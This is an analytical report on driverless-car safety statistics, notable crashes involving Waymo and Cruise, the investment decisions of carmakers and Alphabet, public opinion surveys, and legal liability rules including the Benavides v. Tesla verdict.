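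Waymo estimates the human rates from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it assumes that 32% are not reported to the police, which raises the human rate by almost half. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published this method after peer review, most recently with data for 56.7 million miles, and the safety page applies it to newer data. Waymo's employees wrote much of that research, but they publish the crash identifiers and mileage behind it, so others can repeat the calculations.

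These adjustments make a large difference. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27. Unreported crashes account for only a small part of that gap. Most of it must come from comparing Waymo with drivers on the city's crowded streets rather than across the whole Bay Area. That choice is reasonable because Waymo's cars drive on those streets, but it makes the size of the benefit depend on a model.

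A harsher test compares Waymo's own injury rate, which includes minor injuries that might never be reported to police, with the IIHS human rate, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes. This comparison mixes different years and is biased against Waymo, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower (0.67 against 1.49). The true reduction in injury crashes is probably between 55% and Waymo's figure of 82%.

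Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on police reports. Another study that Waymo helped to write, with the insurer Swiss Re, examined claims that other people made for damage or injury. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did. Compared only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Modern safety features such as AEB therefore explain little of the difference, whereas Tesla's figures look much better because they are compared with those of older cars.

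Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an "unbiased, transparent analysis" and wanted controlled experiments. Six months later, the IIHS study addressed part of his complaint, because its researchers did not work for Waymo. They still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions.

Liu and Koopman also object to combining miles driven by different versions of the software, since an update could make the cars less safe overnight. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS data fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The average therefore does not seem to hide a decline in safety in those years, but it is still a poor guide to how safe the cars will be after the next update.

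Missy Cummings, now at George Mason University, argues that Waymo can't claim its cars are safe without disclosing how much help they get from people. But a comparison of the service's crash rate with that of human drivers should include the remote workers' help, because they are part of the service. Her objection matters more for predicting what will happen if each worker has to look after many more cars.

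Zipper adds that a lower crash rate per mile won't reduce deaths if robotaxis greatly increase driving. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but that calculation is wrong. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a Waymo trip replaces a bus ride or a walk, nearly every mile adds some risk. The effect on a city therefore depends on what passengers would have done otherwise, which neither Waymo nor its critics have shown.

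### Three deaths

Serious crashes matter most, but Waymo's record on them is still limited. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any driverless car up to the end of 2024. Over the same period, human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in three. Waymo's clean record up to 2024 could therefore have been luck alone.

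At least three fatal crashes have since involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was among seven vehicles caught up in a San Francisco crash that NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal one involving a car with no driver.

In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a passing car then struck him in the road and drove off. The Waymo had no passengers.

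In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026) reports that this Waymo was also empty and that it slowed before the impact.

According to the available accounts, Waymo's car did not start any of these crashes. They still count, because the human figure also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong.

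By the end of June 2026, Waymo had two known fatal crashes in 271 million miles. At the human rate, about six would be expected over that distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. Waymo was adding about 17 million miles a month in the first half of the year. If it kept up that pace, it would have passed 350 million miles by the end of November, with three known fatal crashes, compared with nearly eight expected at the human rate. The chance of three or fewer would be about 5%.

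The evidence on deaths has therefore begun to favour Waymo slightly. One more fatal crash would noticeably weaken that evidence, and the human rate comes from an earlier period and slightly different places. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, reached a less favourable result in January 2026 by comparing two rates that are measured differently. He divided 127 million Waymo miles by two fatal crashes to get one per 64 million miles, which is worse than the national average of about one death per 80 million miles. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national average counts one death across both cars' miles, while a count like Waymo's, of the crashes each car was involved in, would count the crash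 once for each car. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a fatal crash every 45 million miles when measured the same way as Waymo, so two in 127 million was already slightly better than average.

Waymo has also tried to make up for the shortage of miles by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show what the cars might do in crashes that people cause, but they don't cover deaths from mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

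### Stopping in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi with nobody at the wheel. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then made the mistake of pulling over to the side of the road, which dragged her about 20 feet, though she survived.

Moving out of traffic after a collision is normally the safe thing to do, but here it probably added to her injuries. A human driver would most likely have realised that someone was under the car.

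Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. California fined it after concluding that it had been less than truthful, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order over its incomplete report of the crash. Cruise had stopped its driverless service within weeks of the crash, and General Motors later closed the company. Such omissions also matter for the statistics, because the IIHS study depends on companies' descriptions of their own crashes. Leaving out what a car did after the first impact could make a serious crash look minor.

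Waymo's cars have made the opposite mistake, staying still when they should have moved. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. The foot was not broken. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise.

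For that article, one of its writers read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others something struck it from another direction. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four. The accounts are Waymo's own, but the pattern is consistent with the IIHS study, in which Waymo's cars seldom struck another vehicle.

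Waymos don't seem to be hit from behind more often than other cars, so the number of rear-end crashes doesn't necessarily mean that they brake too suddenly for the people behind them, although in a couple of the 78 the car may have braked for something that wasn't there. In the IIHS study, Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but with 13 crashes the true difference could be zero. Waymo's larger count has 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, compared with the 169 it would expect from human drivers. This is the smallest improvement for any type of crash in its injury figures, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

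One of the 78 crashes shows a weakness in how Waymo counts. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but the fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

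Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because it includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. This is reasonable because police records of human crashes also leave out cars that nobody hit. But a driverless car that stops where no person would may cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, and neither set of figures would show the difference.

### School buses and a child near a school

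Many of Waymo's worst errors haven't caused a crash. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed one of its cars illegally passing a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin listed 19 such incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses are running, according to The Robot Report. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

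The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a remote worker's wrong answer led a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. A second incident followed two days later. NTSB investigators found that six vehicles in all passed the bus during the first incident, so human drivers made the same mistake. Their mistakes don't excuse Waymo's, and one software fault can put the same error into every car in the fleet.

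Waymo recalled its cars again in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might detect a flooded lane they couldn't cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Separately, there had been a crash near a school a month after the first school bus recall.

On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that a human driver would not have slowed as much. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB says a remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

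Braking quickly may not have been enough. The limit on that street was 25 mph, but the crash happened 40 feet from a zone where it was 15. A careful person who saw children arriving at school might already have been going slower. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering about 3,000 cars. In the crash statistics, the crash counts as one minor injury, but if the investigators conclude that the car should have slowed earlier, the same fault could matter outside every school on Waymo's routes.

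### Companies that publish less

No other American company has published enough data for a comparable crash rate. Cruise had 50 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged a person might report to the police, 41 of them with no driver in the car. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of those 41 (22%), compared with ten of Waymo's 64 (16%). The difference could easily be chance. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can say whether its cars crashed more often than people do.

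Tesla's robotaxis had two injury crashes in July 2025 and reported none between August and the middle of March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Tesla redacts the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't judge those crashes the way the IIHS researchers judged Waymo's. The cars also had a safety monitor aboard for most of the miles they drove in that period.

Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July 2026, too few to show much. By the end of September they had driven roughly two million. At the human rate in the IIHS study, that distance would produce about three injury crashes, which is beginning to be informative, but Tesla would have to publish its monthly mileage and unredacted crash reports for others to make the comparison. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* tries to estimate the rates anyway, but warns that for every company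 except Waymo the answer needs "a dizzying number of assumptions".

Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, at least one with a test driver aboard. May Mobility, which runs small services in several American cities, reported two. In one of these, in Atlanta, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. The hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

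The largest gap in public crash data is in China, where the government publishes none. Apollo Go, the driverless-taxi service of the technology company Baidu, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, over twice the distance in the IIHS study. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, says censors remove people's posts about the cars' failures. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether Apollo Go's cars are safer than Waymo's or much more dangerous.

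A fleet that shares its software and remote support can fail everywhere at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Years of good crash rates may give no warning of such a failure. At the beginning of April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Waymo had a milder failure in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and many of its cars stopped and blocked junctions.

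## What carmakers, investors and the public have backed

Companies had to decide whether to pay for driverless cars years before anyone had enough crash data to judge their safety. Many funded driverless projects from 2016 to 2021. Between 2022 and 2024, Ford, Volkswagen, Apple and GM abandoned large driverless projects, and Ford and GM moved engineers to driver assistance. Investment has since returned to driverless taxis, but most of it has gone to Waymo, and much of that came from Waymo's parent company.

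### The boom

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 for $581 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, and in 2020 Volkswagen became an equal partner. In 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, and Honda pledged $2.75 billion. Waymo, which Alphabet had funded alone, took its first outside investment in 2020 and raised $2.5 billion more in 2021.

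The first taxi company to operate without paying drivers could hope to undercut its competitors. Carmakers also had reason to fear that cheap robotaxis would reduce car sales. GM planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, but Cruise brought in less than half of that in total between 2016 and late 2024.

### Ford decides not to wait

Ford announced on 26 October 2022 that it was closing Argo, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, the chief executive, explained the decision in Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He cited an estimate that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4, yet said "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale".

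An analyst asked whether Ford was giving up on driverless cars. Farley replied that the technology was only part of the cost. He said a driverless taxi company would also need depots, detailed maps of every area, an enormous fleet, and cars with human drivers for weather the driverless ones couldn't handle. John Lawler, the finance chief, thought a meaningful business was more than five years away.

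Ford could have kept funding Argo. It had $32 billion in cash, and Lawler said it was "not capital constrained". But Ford had expected Argo to raise money on the stock market, which looked much harder by late 2022, and Argo had failed to attract new investors, according to DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems*. Volkswagen withdrew after Ford made its decision, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022).

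Ford took on several hundred of Argo's engineers to develop a Level 3 version of BlueCruise. It expected this to make money sooner, but the existing business was tiny. Just Auto reported that 83,000 owners had enrolled in Ford's assistance systems by then. If all of them had paid BlueCruise's launch price of $600 for three years of service, Ford would have received about $17 million a year.

The replacement, Level 3, has also taken longer than planned. Farley pointed to electric cars due between 2023 and 2025 when asked when it would arrive, but Ford now says it will arrive in 2028.

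### Apple and GM follow

Apple ended its car project in February 2024 after about a decade, having never announced a car or published the project's cost. According to press reports, it had already scaled back its plans from a fully driverless car to one with driver assistance, so its exit is poor evidence that assistance was the better business. Apple moved some of the staff to generative AI.

GM funded Cruise, its robotaxi company, for longer. After Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco, GM's executives said for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back (Mathews, 2024). They stopped the funding on 10 December 2024, by which time Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses, according to KQED.

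In its announcement, GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand, and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". S&P Global reports that GM had looked for outside investors to share the cost. GM merged Cruise's engineers with the team behind Super Cruise and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Its shares rose about 3% in after-hours trading.

The competition GM mentioned came from other driverless services, mainly Waymo, so GM was conceding that it had fallen behind in driverless taxis, not that people would rather supervise the car.

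### The money comes back to Waymo

Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation above $45 billion. In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion, and Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) valued the company at $126 billion. By early December it was in preliminary talks to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026).

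Outsiders have risked less than these valuations suggest. Alphabet supplied about $13 billion of the $16 billion Waymo raised, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), though Waymo did not confirm the split. That leaves about $3 billion from other investors, roughly what SoftBank and Honda each offered Cruise in 2018.

In October 2026 Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that some of the money will help pay for expanding the fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000. Lenders charged 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated that Waymo's revenue in February 2026 was running at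 $355 million a year. Waymo has grown since, but the size of the margin shows that lenders didn't consider the loan safe.

Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits or losses. It includes the company in a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). A year earlier the division had lost $1.43 billion. Other Bets also sells internet services and funds other projects, so Waymo's own loss is smaller by an unknown amount.

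Waymo's main rivals in the United States are also funded by larger businesses. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020, and Tesla funds its robotaxis from its car business. In China, Baidu funds Apollo Go from its internet business. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, have relied more on stock market investors. Both listed in New York in late 2024 and again in Hong Kong in November 2025, where together they raised a little over $1 billion.

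### Who pays for the car and the driver

A carmaker that sells partial automation adds sensors and software to a car it was going to sell anyway, and it can start earning with the first one it sells. The customer buys, cleans and charges the car, and supervises the system without pay. The customer also usually bears most of the responsibility for a crash, though courts have begun to question that.

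A driverless taxi company has to pay for all these things itself. At an assumed $100,000 each, Waymo's next 16,000 cars would cost $1.6 billion before any of them carried a passenger. In return, the company keeps the money that would have gone to the driver.

If a driver costs $25 an hour and completes two rides in that time, removing the driver saves $12.50 a ride. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, so it would save about $325 million a year. Five times as many cars, each as busy as today's, would save about $1.6 billion a year. That is still less than Other Bets lost in one quarter, and the cost of the cars' sensors, cleaning and remote workers would offset some of the saving.

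Much of the loss presumably comes from spending on research and new cities, which Waymo could cut back once it had a national service. The business could then become very profitable if the cars get cheaper and development costs stop rising with the number of cities. Waymo has shown that it can run a driverless service, but it hasn't yet published evidence that it can make money from one.

### Level 3, the product that fell between

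Conditional automation seemed to combine the advantages of both businesses, because customers would still buy the car and would also get time back from the drive. Three carmakers put it on sale.

| System | First offered | Where it could drive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, March 2021 | Expressway jams, up to 50 km/h | Honda leased 100 cars and stopped making the model within a year |
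| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, May 2022, then California and Nevada | Motorway traffic up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany | Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, spring 2024 | Motorway traffic up to 60 km/h | BMW reportedly dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026 |

Honda's system was always a trial in an expensive saloon. Mercedes offered Drive Pilot to ordinary customers, but few wanted it enough to pay for it, and it was costly to build. A Level 3 car needs backup steering and brakes, and usually lidar, because the system has to keep the car safe until the driver takes back control. The carmaker therefore pays for much of the equipment a Level 4 car needs, but the customer can use the system only in slow motorway traffic and decent weather.

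American customers paid $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in suitable traffic jams on 240 days a year would get 80 hours of free time, at about $31 an hour. Most people are in such jams less often, so they would pay more per hour.

Mercedes instead promoted a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. It costs less to build and does more of the driving, though the driver must supervise it. Mercedes has said it intends to return to Level 3 with a version for higher speeds, and GM and Ford are planning motorway systems too. A system that worked at up to 130 km/h would be useful on most motorway trips. The early failures are therefore stronger evidence against a feature confined to traffic jams than against Level 3 itself.

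### What people say they want

In surveys, Americans consistently say they want better driver assistance and distrust driverless cars. When the motoring organisation AAA asked drivers in 2025 what carmakers should concentrate on, 78% gave priority to better safety systems and 13% to self-driving, according to My Central Oregon's *AAA*. About two-thirds wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that six in ten were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 53% would not choose a robotaxi.

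AAA asked people to rank two things that carmakers can develop together, so a driver who chose safety systems might still welcome a driverless car. But other surveys have measured comfort directly, with similar results. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

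The growth of driverless taxis has not made people much more confident in self-driving vehicles. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), based on 2,898 vehicle owners, reports a confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. While 54% had high trust in a driverless car to pick up food, 31% had high trust in one to carry children. The survey leaves out people who don't own a vehicle, including many who can't drive and have the most to gain from driverless cars.

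Experience may change people's minds. In Pew's survey, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. But the ride may explain only part of the gap, because people who already liked the idea were more likely to try it.

Some of those riders may not have been in a driverless car. Five per cent of American adults is about 13 million people, and Waymo had given just over 20 million rides by the time of the survey. Some rides carried several people, but many others must have gone to regular customers. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) also puts recent users at 5% in Los Angeles County, where anyone can book a Waymo. People elsewhere are unlikely to have nearly as much experience. Some of Pew's respondents may have counted a trip in a friend's Tesla. JD Power found that 42% of vehicle owners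 could not correctly identify full automation.

### What people pay for

People's spending gives a more favourable picture of both kinds of automation. Tesla has 1.74 million subscriptions to its supervised system. But Tesla's buyers are hardly typical, and a subscription that comes with a new car doesn't show that the owner would renew it. Drivers were using GM's Super Cruise for more than 10 million miles a month in late 2024.

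Waymo's paid rides rose from about 200,000 a week in early 2025 to 450,000 in December, according to Sacra, and passed 500,000 in 2026. Based on these figures, growth seems to have slowed, but the latest figure is a minimum and the actual number may be much higher.

A taxi company can do well with a small minority of the public as customers. If 7% of adults in a large city are very comfortable with driverless cars, that is enough to fill several thousand taxis. The sceptical majority still matters because they vote and share the road with the cars. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found that people in Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla run large fleets, supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

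The AAA surveys show a preference for cars that help the driver, but almost no respondents had a driverless taxi to compare them with. Respondents also didn't have to buy the features they said they wanted. Drivers said they wanted automatic emergency braking, but they got it mainly because carmakers fitted it to nearly every new car.

### Drivers and a city against the robotaxis

People whose living depends on driving have a more specific objection, which is that they could lose their jobs to driverless cars. In Britain, where Waymo plans to carry passengers in London, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found 73% of people uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the study. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most.

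Few driving jobs can have been lost so far. At two rides an hour, Waymo's half a million rides a week would take human drivers 250,000 hours, equivalent to about 6,000 full-time jobs across the United States. The true loss is smaller, since not every ride replaced a taxi ride. But Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities, where taxi and ride-hailing drivers can already see the competition. A fleet of 20,000 cars would do the work of about 30,000 drivers.

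In 2023 Cruise and Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agency and fire department objected. Firefighters had recorded dozens of incidents of robotaxis getting in their way, some of them at emergencies. Taxi drivers and the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry and delivery drivers, also opposed the companies. That July, protesters found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

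The companies also had local supporters. Some blind residents told the commission that human drivers had refused to take their guide dogs.

The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August, after hours of public comment. San Francisco could object to the expansion but not block it, because the state of California controls these permits. A week later a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet. In October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in a crash.

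The city and the drivers lost the vote, but Cruise, one of the two companies they had tried to stop, was then forced out because of its own conduct. Waymo kept its permit and opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. The area now has Waymo's largest fleet.

Opponents have done better where elected politicians decide. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow paid driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers had campaigned against the proposal.

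### Did assistance win?

Companies with plenty of money chose driver assistance, which is the best evidence that it had won. Ford had the cash to continue with Argo, a driverless-car company, but decided that the same engineers would be worth more working on cars with a driver. GM made a similar choice two years later. During those years, driver assistance reached millions of customers, while driverless taxis carried passengers in a handful of cities.

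Ford and GM had changed their minds about how soon driverless cars would make money and who should build them first, but neither said that keeping a person in charge made for a better or safer car. Ford said it still believed in Level 4, and it put its new engineers to work on Level 3, which is closer to replacing the driver than to helping one. GM described driver assistance as a step toward fully autonomous personal vehicles.

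Ford and GM could each have paid for a few years of losses as large as those of Other Bets, so the opposite explanation, that most firms couldn't afford to wait, isn't quite right either. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion in one quarter, about 5% of Alphabet's $40.6 billion operating profit for the same period. Four such quarters would have used up about 70% of the adjusted operating profit that Ford expected for 2022, and 55% of what GM (2025) reported for 2024. But shareholders of either carmaker would have had to give up most of their profits for a business that might never have worked, when the company also needed money for electric cars.

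Survival depended on more than money. Cruise lost its permits because of a crash and how the company reported it, and a richer owner would not have prevented either. Waymo had started earlier and was already running a public driverless service when Ford gave up.

The retreat of 2022–24 is therefore weak evidence that people prefer to stay in charge, or that they should. It shows that carmakers who had to satisfy shareholders each year backed the product they could sell immediately. The renewed investment is also weak evidence for the other side, because Alphabet has supplied most of Waymo's new equity and can absorb the loss if the bet fails. In October 2022, Lawler forecast that a meaningful driverless business was more than five years away. Four years later, Waymo has the passengers for such a business but has not yet shown a profit.

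## What regulators and courts require

The choice between assistance and autonomy affects who is responsible when the car makes a mistake. A carmaker can blame a customer who was supposed to be supervising the car, but a driverless taxi company has no such person to blame. Responsibility for a crash can mean facing prosecution, compensating victims or recalling the cars, and the law may assign these to different people.

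### Why the supervisor is legally the driver

Traffic laws place most duties on drivers, who must obey speed limits, give way and avoid hitting people. Drivers keep these duties when they switch on a system that steers. Partial automation fits the law easily because, by definition, a person must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

Prosecutors have treated paid supervisors the same way. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, they charged the safety driver but found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

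In civil cases in most American states, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and people who sue recover nothing if most of it was their own. This rule protects carmakers when their own customers sue, because jurors will often put most of the blame on a driver who was looking at a phone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Tesla's largest defeat, however, came in a case about two bystanders.

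### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

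McGee settled separately. At Tesla's trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the name "Autopilot" misled people.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

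| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of it | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla | About $243 million |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

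The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what engineers knew when the car was made, and the brief calls the three missing features unusual for that time.

These features were unusual, but GM's Super Cruise had had two of them, the limit on roads and the camera, since 2017. It is harder to show that they would have saved Benavides. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have been steering and might still have bent down for his phone.

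The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about which compensation figure to use. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which sets the limit at $387 million, so the jury's $200 million could stand. Using only Tesla's share would set the limit at about $128 million and cut the total award to $170 million. The Chamber argues that, by Bloom's method, a company 1% responsible for $1 million of harm could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement about the limit, which the plaintiffs interpret differently.

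The appeals court could also remove the punitive damages altogether. In 2025 a Florida state court refused to allow punitive damages for the 2019 Delray Beach crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards, and that Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it. Federal courts normally follow such rulings on state law. Without punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million, less than the settlement it turned down.

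The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

### Rules on names and attention

Regulators have also begun to hold carmakers responsible for how they describe supervised systems. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge largely agreed, and in December 2025 the department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless it changed its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the "Full Self-Driving" name, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. This avoided a halt to its sales, according to a headline in Claims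 Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The process took about three and a half years.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers driver assistance systems in Europe and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States or China. The driver remains responsible for driving, but the carmaker has to keep the driver engaged. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must issue an alert. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must strengthen the alert and eventually stop. Carmakers may not describe the system misleadingly, and they must report safety-critical events to the authority that approved it.

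China tightened its rules after a crash on 29 March 2025 that killed three students in a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway in Anhui province. According to data Xiaomi released, the car was using driver assistance at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle at roadworks and alerted the driver. The driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h a few seconds after the alert.

The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for supervised systems. It also told them not to test unfinished features on customers and tightened its control of software updates. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory safety standard for supervised systems. The limits on customer testing make it harder for a company in China to follow Tesla's plan of selling a supervised system early and improving it on the road.

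More accurate names should prevent some misunderstandings, but in the test-track experiments, explicit instructions about a system's limits did not prevent crashes. The UN rules on monitoring cover drivers' behavior as well as their beliefs.

### When the system becomes the driver

With conditional automation, the law has to establish who was driving at a particular second. UN Regulation 157 deals with this partly through technical requirements for the car. It has covered Level 3 motorway systems at up to 60 km/h since 2021 and up to 130 km/h since 2023. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The car must also record when the system was on, when it requested a handover and when the person took control, so investigators can tell who was driving.

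The regulation also sets standards for how well the system must drive in some situations. If another car cuts in, for instance, the benchmark is a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The system must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. National law, not Regulation 157, determines who compensates a victim.

Even before it regulated automated driving, Germany made the registered keeper of a car liable for injuries it causes, even if nobody was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. A victim therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, although the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In 2017 Germany allowed drivers using Level 3 systems to look away from the road, and it doubled the limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million when the system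 was driving. A 2021 law allows driverless operation in approved areas. It requires a "technical supervisor" who must be able to approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off, but need not watch the car constantly.

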